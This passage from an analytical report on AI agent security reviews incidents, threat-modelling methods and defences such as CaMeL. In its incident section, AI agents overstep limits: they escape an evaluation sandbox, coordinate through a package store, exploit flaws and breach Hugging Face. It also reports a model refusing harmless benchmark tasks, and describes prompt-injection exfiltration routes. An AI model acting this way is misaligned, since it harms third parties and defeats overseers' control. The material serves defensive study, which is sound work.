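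The second, larger incident happened in July, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for other ways to pass.

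The agents turned Artifactory, a store from which the sandboxes could install software packages, into a message board. The unsolved set accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there. On 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers, might have useful material. They found its users' login credentials exposed online and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

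The attacker got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that made the software processing it run the attacker's code, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published the disclosure before it knew who the attacker was. As with the support assistant, material from an outsider entered a component that had access the outsider lacked. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It closed both routes that the dataset had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

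When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted models. The suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing also applies here, since the same commands can be used in an attack or an investigation.

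Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that agents joined despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true, and an agent that means no harm but knowingly exceeds its task is still a security problem.

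OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but let the run continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

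OpenAI has removed Artifactory from that research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions. It has also expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

OpenAI attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and received messages from one another. All of these surely contributed, but "rare" is doubtful. The agent in the Medicare case was researching medicines, not taking a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

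### A break-in through ordinary software

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the flaws were in administrative and sales software and that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

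Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of information from IT, sales and human resources. It said that its source code, its model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It also said that it had blocked Cathedral's access on the day its monitoring detected some of the activity, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. The companies seem to broadly agree on what the agents reached but disagree about how much it matters.

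The attack used AI, but it did not depend on a malfunction in any of Anthropic's models. The failure was at the boundary between Anthropic's internal data and the outside programs connected to it. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI coding startup Cognition, called such connections an enormous problem for everyone. The support company is exposed in the same way if it uses an outside vendor's software for its customer database.

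### What a model evaluation could have found

| Incident | The model's part | What was weak around it | What a model evaluation could have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Followed instructions in a stranger's e-mail | An approved domain that passed data on | That the model sometimes follows injected text |
| Cline | May have followed instructions in a bug report | A shared cache, an unanswered warning and a live token | That the model sometimes follows injected text |
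| Medicare portal | Got round access blocks unprompted | A public interface that ran instructions without a login | That the model tends to get round blocks |
| Hugging Face | Left its sandbox and broke into other systems | Flaws in the package store and in dataset processing | That the model tends to get round blocks |
| Anthropic's business systems | None | Flaws in third-party software | Nothing about this fault |

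In the EchoLeak and Cline cases, a prompt-injection test would have shown the owners that some injections succeed, which they should have assumed anyway. It would not have revealed the automatic image fetch in EchoLeak or the shared cache in Cline. A more resistant model would have made both attacks harder, but a design reviewer could have noticed either weakness without running the model.

A model evaluation would have been more useful to OpenAI, because part of its problem was how its models tended to behave. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was GPT-5.6 Sol, which often looked for a way past access-denied errors in the tests published with Astra. The other was an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more as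 training went on. Some of this probing had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing researchers' plain set-up with the system prompt and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could cut this rate by more than 99%. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its products are better protected than its research environment was. But if OpenAI had run the evaluation beforehand only on the Codex configuration, it could have got a reassuring result and still suffered the breach.

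The Hugging Face breach happened during a model evaluation, so the evaluation itself needed a security design. Because some of the models' safeguards were switched off, security depended heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI's sandboxes had a network boundary, but many of them shared one set of credentials for Artifactory, which could reach places the sandboxes could not.

EchoLeak and Cline involved much the same mistake. Microsoft had restricted the domains from which a page could load content, Cline had denied its helper permission to change code, and OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet. Each restriction could be bypassed through a component that the company trusted, respectively a Microsoft service, a cache and a package store. Checking only the model's own permissions will miss such routes. Finding them requires checking what every component that the model can influence is able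 to reach. For example, if an outside analytics service reads the logs kept by the support company's software, customer records could leave the company without the assistant sending any email.

### Incidents that nobody reports

These cases show that certain kinds of failure happen, but not how often. Nobody has published how many companies ran Copilot during the months when EchoLeak worked, or how many AI assistants with command-line access have never caused trouble. Without such figures, we can't tell from five incidents whether AI systems fail more often than other software, or which of the three causes is most common.

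The five cases are also far from a random sample. Researchers found the EchoLeak and Anthropic flaws, and security firms have commercial reasons to publicise what they find. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. The Medicare breach might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not gone through old records after the Hugging Face breach. Collections of incidents, including OWASP's, have the same gaps. Cline is the only case in which a hostile outsider definitely exploited a weakness, so the five cases are poor evidence about how criminals attack AI systems.

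Most of the explanations also come from organisations with a reputation to protect. Cline judged its own incident to be minor, and OpenAI itself tested whether its production safeguards would have caught the agents, using an incident whose details it already knew. Both assessments may still be right. Thefts that nobody notices are probably the most underrepresented incidents in the public record. If a stranger used a well-worded e-mail to get a single customer's record out of the support assistant, the look-up and the reply would both appear ordinary in the company's logs.

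## How is a threat model for a deployed AI system made?

The support company has to work out from its assistant's design how the assistant will fail, because it can't learn this from other companies' incidents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, organises this work around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team has done a good enough job.

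### From a diagram to a list of threats

The company first sets the scope, which covers everything from when an e-mail arrives to when a reply is sent: the mailbox, the application software, the hosted model, both tools, the customer database and the logs. The company leaves out the supplier's data centres, which it can't inspect, and instead asks the supplier for evidence about them, as OWASP AI Exchange advises. Too narrow a scope misses important attack routes. If Cline had analysed only its bug-sorting helper, it would have missed the cache that the helper shared with the release job.

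The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) lists the diagram's elements as processes, data stores, external entities such as users, the flows between them, and trust boundaries. The support assistant has one external entity (the people who write in), two processes (the application software and the model) and three stores (the mailbox, the customer database and the logs), connected by eight flows. E-mail travels from the correspondent to the mailbox and then to the application. The application exchanges text in both directions with the model and with the database, sends replies to correspondents, and copies everything to the logs.

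The company then lists its assets. Customer records matter most, followed by the ability to send mail in the company's name, which a fraudster could use for phishing. The logs are an asset too, because they contain copies of records. Uninterrupted service matters less, since staff could answer the mail themselves for a day.

The most likely adversary is a stranger who wants one particular person's address, or as many records as possible to sell. Strangers can send any number of messages, read the replies and adjust their wording, but they can't log in to anything. A dishonest customer can do slightly more, because customers fill in parts of their own records. Employees and outside vendors who can read the logs don't need prompt injection to get this information.

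The diagram shows two trust boundaries in addition to the three around the model. One is between the logs and whoever reads them. The other is inside the customer database, where a record may contain a delivery note that the customer wrote. The model reads that note whenever it looks up the record, so hostile instructions can also reach the model from the company's own data.

To find attack routes, the company can draw an attack tree, which *ThreatForest* (2026) counts among the foundations of threat analysis. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into sub-goals joined by AND or OR. Suppose the goal is to read Mrs Jones's record. The attacker could go through the assistant OR the logs OR the supplier OR the database. The branch through the assistant joins the three parts of the lethal trifecta by AND: hostile text in the input, access to her record, and a reply that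 reaches the attacker. Blocking any one of these closes the branch, so the company can tolerate a model that sometimes follows instructions in hostile text if its software reliably blocks the look-up. But the company has to close every OR branch, because controlling the assistant doesn't protect the record if an analytics vendor can read the logs.

One attack through the assistant needs no prompt injection. An attacker could forge Mrs Jones's address as the sender, set a different address for replies, and ask for a copy of her details, and the model would be working as intended when it answered.

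The company ranks each threat by likelihood and impact. For likelihood, OWASP AI Exchange lists factors including the attacker's access, motive and resources, the risk of getting caught, and the number of potential attackers. For an injected e-mail, these all suggest a high likelihood, since anyone can try, attempts cost almost nothing, and few attackers would expect to be caught. Without incident statistics, the ranking can't be much more precise than "high", "medium" and "low".

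Finally, the company decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and records its remaining assumptions. The ratings below are for the assistant before the company adds any of the controls.

| Threat | Route | Likelihood / impact | Main control | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider obtains another customer's record | An e-mail tells the model to look it up and send it | High / high | Software allows look-ups only of the verified sender's record | Nobody has hijacked the customer's mailbox |
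| Outsider impersonates a customer | Forged sender, different reply address | Medium / high | Software authenticates the sender and replies only to the address on file | The address on file is correct |
| Phishing in the company's name | An e-mail makes the model write to other people | High / medium | Software blocks all other recipients | No other program lets the model send mail |
| Instructions hidden in a record | A customer puts them in a delivery note | Medium / medium | The same limits on look-ups and recipients | No other AI system with wider access reads the notes |
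| Records leak through logs | An employee or vendor reads stored conversations | Medium / high | Software removes personal details before logging | The removal catches unusual formats |
| Records leak at the supplier | Each look-up sends a record there in readable form | Low / high | Software sends only the fields a reply needs | The supplier keeps to its retention terms |
| Service stops or costs soar | Someone sends a flood of long e-mails | Medium / low | Limits per sender and per day | Staff can take over for a day |

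The last column matters because a false assumption can undo a control that works as designed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) shows how to record assumptions carefully. It analyses a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments, and separates three baseline assumptions from eight security requirements. It takes the assumptions as given and looks for ways to violate the requirements. For example, it assumes that no language model runs the screen on which a user approves a payment, but it requires the screen to show the payment accurately. A developer who later adds AI-written summaries to that screen can see at once that the analysis no longer applies.

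### How far to trust the model

The company's assumption about the model itself changes the design most. The company can treat the model as trusted, open to manipulation, or possibly hostile.

If the company trusts the model, a system prompt instruction not to reveal one customer's data to another counts as a security control. The remaining work is conventional, such as protecting the database password and encrypting traffic. Trusting the model is hard to defend for any system that reads strangers' e-mail.

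If the model is open to manipulation, the company has to assume that anyone who wrote part of the input may be choosing the output. The line in the system prompt may still prevent some mistakes, but it no longer counts as a control. OWASP AI Exchange likewise advises designers to assume that some injections will get past training and filters, and to build access control outside the model. The company could reasonably let the assistant open any record when an employee asks through an internal form, provided that the input contains no text from outsiders, so even the delivery notes would have to be removed from the records first.

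A possibly hostile model might do damage even when all its input comes from people the company trusts, so the company has to drop the exemption for employees. The model need not be malicious to do damage. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete a test. The company also can't rely on the model's own account of what it did, or use a second copy of the same model as the only check on the first. The software that confines the model has to withstand a capable attacker on the inside, which OpenAI's package store did not.

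The specification for Google's payment protocol treats every role played by a language model as a potential attacker. A shopping agent can buy things while its user is away, but the merchant and the payment companies each check that the purchase falls within limits the user has signed. Aviv and colleagues found that someone who manipulates the product listings or messages the agent reads before buying can steer it towards a purchase that passes every check but isn't what the user wanted.

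Treating the model as hostile rather than manipulable makes much less difference for the support assistant than for an agent that can run commands. If the software shows the assistant's model only the record of the customer it is answering, even a hostile model has nobody else's data to leak, though it could still mislead that customer. A hostile model that can run commands could search for flaws that no outsider has told it about.

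### What each method adds

Published methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts. STRIDE, which *TRACE* (2026) attributes to Kohnfelder and Garg at Microsoft, starts from the diagram. The analyst checks each element against whichever of six categories apply to it: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Usually two categories apply to an external entity, six to a process, and three to a store or flow, so the support assistant's diagram produces 2 + 12 + 9 + 24 = 47 questions. Most will reveal no real threat, and *TRACE* lists this "threat explosion" among the method's weaknesses. But the question about spoofing at the external entity leads directly to the forged sender address.

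STRIDE is less helpful with prompt injection. *TRACE* objects that its categories don't cover who is acting or whether the action was authorised. When an injected e-mail makes the assistant send out a record, the assistant is using valid credentials for an action it is allowed to take. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that STRIDE assumes deterministic systems and doesn't naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning, although researchers have sorted 38 threats to a popular tool-connection protocol into its categories. STRIDE can probably classify an injection once somebody has thought of it, but it is less likely to help anyone think of one. *ASTRIDE* (2025) extends the method to agents for this reason.

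MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, starts from what attackers do. Its catalogue *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques for attacking AI systems under 16 tactics, such as initial access and exfiltration. The most serious threat to the support assistant matches three ATLAS entries in sequence: a malicious prompt arrives through a public channel such as e-mail, the assistant's tools collect data, and another tool sends the data out.

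Each entry has a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. The first two steps of the assistant's chain have the next label, "Demonstrated", and the third has the highest, "Realized". Planting instructions in a data source that an agent's tool reads is only "Feasible", which supports ranking the delivery note below the direct e-mail. The catalogue can also help the company find weak controls. For example, if the company disabled the tools whenever new outside text arrived, attackers could get around this by telling the model to wait for a later turn before acting, a technique described in one entry.

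Analysts can also use ATLAS to decide where controls would do most good. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's intruder installed, to look for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticised ATLAS for its gaps on agents and for relying on documented attacks. MITRE has since done a lot about the gaps, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly releases. But a catalogue of documented attacks will always lag behind an inventive attacker. Analysts also need ATT&CK, the older companion to ATLAS, which covers attacks on conventional IT and lists 227 techniques against enterprise systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).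 The intrusion into Anthropic's business software would mostly fall under ATT&CK.

OWASP AI Exchange starts from a list of threats and uses questions to eliminate those that don't apply, so that companies don't pay for protection they don't need. The support company doesn't train its model, so it can drop poisoning of its own training data, but it has to consider whether someone has tampered with the supplier's model. It also has to consider indirect prompt injection, because it inserts outsiders' text into the input. An owner whose only worry is leaked data can disregard injection if the system has no way of sending data to an attacker. EchoLeak shows how hard that is to establish, since Copilot leaked data by loading an image. The Exchange warns about image links, but an owner could still answer "no" too quickly when asked whether the system can send data to an attacker.

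The Exchange by design covers only threats to AI-specific assets, and it lists protecting a user database as an example of something to look up elsewhere. The support company's most valuable asset is a user database, so the questions can't be the company's whole threat model.

OWASP's agentic guide (version 1.1) lists 17 threats and provides six questions about how an agent works to determine which ones apply. The support assistant chooses its own steps, uses tools and relies on the sender's identity, so goal manipulation, tool misuse and impersonation all apply. It keeps no memory between conversations and works with no other agents, which rules out memory poisoning and most of the multi-agent threats. No employee approves its actions, so an attacker can't wear down a reviewer with repeated requests, but that threat would apply if the company added an approval step. One of the guide's scenarios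 closely matches this system. In it, an attacker makes a customer service agent extract valuable records and send them out through an automated email system.

The guide is less consistent about models that misbehave unprompted. In its main table, threat T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviour, arises without direct malicious input. But a later description of T7 includes prompt injection as a cause, and the worked example for office assistants is an injection attack. A company that followed that example could easily miss a failure like the one at Hugging Face.

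In a layered scheme, analysts divide an agent into levels and look for threats at each level and between levels. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has seven levels, ranging from the underlying model and its data to the wider ecosystem of agents. Aviv and colleagues used it to find 48 threats to the payment protocol. They scored each threat separately for five ways of deploying the protocol. Eight threats reached the "High" band in at least one deployment, so the same protocol can need different protection depending on how it is deployed.

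*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies threats by seven layers and four timescales, which range from attacks within one model call to attacks that build up across sessions or have no distinct moment of attack. Including timing is useful because it draws attention to cases like the delivery note, which may sit in the database for months before the model reads it. Chu assigned 116 papers to the resulting grid of 28 cells. The six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest timescales make up 21 per cent of the grid but received only 6.3 per cent of the assignments. Chu considers the threats in these cells the most severe. The shortage of research looks real, although one person classified all the papers, but the severity ranking is more open to dispute.

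Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't apply to the many real attacks that cross layers. EchoLeak, for example, passed through the model, document retrieval and the display of web content, so a control at any of these points might have stopped it.

A company with one agent and two tools probably doesn't need a seven-layer analysis. It would find everything in the support assistant's table by answering the Exchange's questions and then applying STRIDE to the diagram, and ATLAS would help with the ranking. The layered schemes are more useful when agents have memories or work with one another.

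### The threat models behind model evaluations

Chu leaves out the misuse of AI by people, for example to write malware, because a separate literature covers it. Many model evaluations belong to that literature. In these evaluations, the adversary is typically the model's own user, and the potential victims are members of the public.

Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account holder had done and mapped the methods to ATT&CK. In this kind of analysis, the model is a tool that the attacker uses against someone else, and the supplier can respond by closing the attacker's account.

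None of this fits an attack on the support assistant very well. The attacker writes to the assistant and has no account with the supplier, which sees only ordinary traffic from a paying customer. If the supplier closed that customer's account, it would cut off the victim. One leaked home address would also fall far below the supplier's threshold for catastrophic cyberattacks.

Dangerous-capability evaluations often specify no attack route, so they leave open where an attacker would use the model's help and what would stand in the way. This is reasonable for a supplier that has to protect against every possible customer. Prompt-injection tests do specify a route, but the testers invent the mailbox and the secrets in it. They can't know that the support company lets customers write delivery notes, or that its software trusts the reply address.

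### Completeness and repeatability

Two competent teams can produce very different threat models of the same system. Tuma and colleagues gave two small teams of automotive experts six hours each to analyze the design of a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. One team documented 27 threats and the other 13, with little overlap. The teams used different versions of STRIDE, which may explain part of the gap. One version lists threats first and ranks them afterwards, while the other starts from the most valuable assets. The team that started from assets found twice as many high-priority threats, but with only one team per version, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the people.

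Larger experiments haven't found a clearly better method either. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams of master's students who examined each element of a diagram with teams who examined each interaction between elements. The interaction teams were more productive and more precise, whereas the element teams had done better on both measures in the original study. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reviews such experiments and reports no significant difference between the two variants, or between attack trees and a method based on misuse cases. It also reports that practitioners agreed threat analysis makes products more secure, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than fewer breaches would be.

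People seem to agree more readily on how serious a known threat is. Aviv and colleagues asked eight experts to rate threats to the payment protocol, and pairs of raters chose the same severity band about 92 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the list missed any threats. The researchers checked that separately by comparing the list with the output of another threat-modelling method.

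Nobody has a complete list of threats to check a threat model against, but two teams working independently can roughly estimate how many threats they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 threats to the support assistant and another finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all threats, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that every threat is equally easy to find, and both teams will tend to find the obvious ones.

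A complete threat model is even harder to make for an agent. OWASP AI Exchange points out that an agent with many tools can combine them in more ways than designers can list in advance, so it also calls for limits and monitoring while the agent runs. The support assistant has only two tools, so its designers can still trace most of the combinations by hand, but each additional tool would make that less practical.

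## Can a design be secure if its model can be fooled?

A design can meet some security claims even if its model can be fooled. The support company can promise that its model won't send Mrs Jones's record to a stranger, even though it can't promise that a stranger's e-mail will never mislead the model, provided that conventional software controls which records the model sees and where its replies go. This kind of claim doesn't depend on an attack success rate, so it holds even if attacks improve or the model becomes easier to mislead.

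*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a general approach in which engineers treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program, and enforce security rules from outside it. Better training is still useful, because it leaves fewer attacks for the rules to stop, but the security argument shouldn't depend on it.

### How the model drops out of the argument

Let *P* be the set of action sequences that a policy enforcement point allows, and *H* the set of sequences that would cause the harm the company wants to rule out. They have to be sequences because looking up a record and sending an e-mail may each be harmless alone. Suppose that:

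1. every action the model proposes passes through the enforcement point before it takes effect, a condition called complete mediation;
2. nobody who controls the model's output can change the enforcement point or the facts it relies on;
3. *P* and *H* have no member in common.

Then no model output can cause the harm, because output has no effect except through *P*. Sending a million e-mails helps an attacker no more than sending one. Least privilege helps with the third condition, since a shorter list of permitted actions is easier to check for harmful ones.

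Rules also have an advantage over training when engineers revise a system. If the enforcement software works and stays the same, narrowing *P* can't bring back a harm that the old rules excluded. Retraining a model can make it more resistant to one attack but less resistant to another.

The first condition is easy to get wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ran `ping` without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address delivered the keys to the attacker's server.

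### Restricting the support assistant

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends breaking up the lethal trifecta of hostile text, private data and a way out. The support assistant has to read strangers' mail and has to answer it, so the company can only cut back the private data. It can't remove that entirely either, but it can reduce it to the record of the person who wrote in:

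1. The mail software checks that the message really came from the address it claims.
2. The application finds the customer with that address on file and stores the customer number where the model can't change it.
3. The look-up tool takes no arguments. It returns that customer's record, or nothing if the address is unknown.
4. The sending tool accepts only the text of a reply. The software fills in the address on file.

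In the original design, the model chose the customer and the recipient, so anyone who controlled the model could choose them too. Now the worst the model's output can do is fetch the writer's own record and mail the writer some text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar restriction for a furniture retailer's chatbot, which could open only the current customer's data during a session.

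Two other requirements are less obvious. The software must clear the model's input between conversations, or Mrs Jones's record might still be there when the next customer writes. Replies should also be plain text without outside links or images. Otherwise, a scammer could send Mrs Jones a message with hidden instructions. If she forwarded it to the company, the scammer could get her details when her mail program loaded an image from the reply, much as in EchoLeak.

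The restriction also makes the assistant less useful. Customers who write from a new address, or on behalf of an elderly parent, will have to wait for an employee.

### Planning before reading

A restricted tool limits what a fooled model can do with it. Another approach is to decide which tools the agent will use before any model reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger consequential actions. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

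| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action the model picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | The details of those actions, such as the body of an e-mail |
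| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and never reads outside text; another reads it and has no tools | The text that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | The data that the program handles |
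| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The first step, which turns the request into a query |

A strict reading of the principle would rule out the support assistant, because its job is to send mail in response to strangers. The practical version requires whatever a stranger triggers to be harmless to everyone else.

Suppose the company later wants the assistant to cancel orders. If it gave the assistant a cancellation tool, a hostile passage in a message that Mrs Jones forwards could make the assistant cancel her order. The company can combine two of the patterns instead. Its developers write one plan for all e-mails. A model without tools reads each message and returns a draft reply and one category from a fixed list. If the category is "cancellation", the software asks Mrs Jones to confirm on the company's website. The hostile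 passage can still make the model choose the wrong category, but the only result is a confirmation request that she can ignore.

### Sandboxes and human approval

Agents that write and run their own code need a sandbox as well, because nobody can list in advance everything a program might do. Podala Narasimha designs one for agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. The design assumes that after an injection the attacker chooses every tool and every argument. The agent's code runs without credentials, either in a small virtual machine or behind an extra layer that handles its requests to the operating system. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw could let the code escape. The agent has no direct network route to the cluster's control interface, which also applies its own rules to agents, such as a ban on deleting workloads.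 An attacker who steals an agent's credentials and bypasses the gateway therefore still can't delete workloads.

A sandbox would add little security to the support assistant, because the assistant runs no code and could do all its damage through the two tools it is supposed to use.

Human approval can cover cases too varied for fixed rules, such as a customer who writes from a new address. The employee should approve an exact action, because if the screen only asks whether the assistant may reply, the employee is approving whatever the model writes next. A safer design shows the recipient and the full text, stores a hash of both (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), and sends only a message that matches the hash. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes in a related way. Its agent works only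 with descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved, and a changed description needs a new approval.

Even exact approvals depend on the person's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can hide data in invisible characters. If the company received 1,000 e-mails a day and an employee spent 30 seconds on each, approvals would take more than eight hours, and the employee would probably stop reading carefully well before the end. The company would do better to save approvals for exceptions and have the software strip invisible characters before the employee reviews a request.

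### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build a general-purpose agent from these ideas. It adds a program and data labels to the dual-LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts.

A privileged model receives the trusted user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, but never sees the data the program will handle. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns a value when the program calls it. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

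Suppose an employee of the support company asks a CaMeL agent to send the warehouse a summary of complaint 214. The privileged model might write:

```
complaint = read_complaint(214)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this complaint", complaint)
send_email("warehouse@company.example", summary)
```

If the complaint contains an instruction to e-mail all customer records to an outsider, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a strange summary. The interpreter will send that summary to the warehouse and stop, because the program has no line that fetches other records or writes to anyone else.

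This protection, called control-flow integrity, doesn't cover the values inside the program. If the employee had asked the agent to send the summary to the address given in the complaint, whoever wrote the complaint would choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter passes them on to any value computed from it. Before each tool call, a short Python function called a policy checks the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call. The company could write a policy that refuses any recipient address taken from a customer's message, or one that requires the recipient to have permission to read the text.

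Labels become less useful when a model combines sources. Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, so the software has to give the output the labels of everything the model read. If the quarantined model summarises complaints from 50 customers, the summary carries restrictions from all 50, and the agent can't send it to any of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and lists it as an open research problem.

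*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, only trusted information determines the program, so untrusted data can influence which of the program's branches runs but can't add one. Second, the interpreter enforces the chosen policy on every tool call. Without any policies, only the first part applies.

The guarantee also assumes that the request comes from someone the company trusts. When the support assistant answers incoming mail, the request is a stranger's e-mail, and CaMeL would offer no protection if the privileged model read it. The company's developers have to supply the trusted program instead, as in the cancellation example, so CaMeL suits the company's staff tools better than its automatic replies.

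### What the protection costs

The usual test of such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, and contains 97 user tasks such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. Attackers have goals of their own, such as obtaining a security code. Pairing each task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases:

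(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629.

The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code checks the final state of the mailbox or bank account, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL originally completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer figures in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL, and called the result MultiAgentDojo. They also used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

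| Model | MultiAgentDojo, undefended | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, undefended | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 lost 13 of the 97 tasks, while the older GPT-4.1 lost 39. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning blind. Fable 5 scored low there partly because it refused 52 harmless tasks, possibly having recognised a security benchmark. It completed 91.1 per cent of the other 45 tasks without a defence and 84.4 per cent with CaMeL.

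Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. If an ordinary agent opens a file and discovers that it needs a second one, it can open that file too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it. CaMeL also needs a description of what every tool returns, since the program has to handle results that the planner never sees. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add instructions to the prompt.

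Full protection reduces task completion by more than these figures show, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL with and without policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. Some of the lost tasks require data flows that a strict policy has to forbid, such as using details from an untrusted file to pay a bill.

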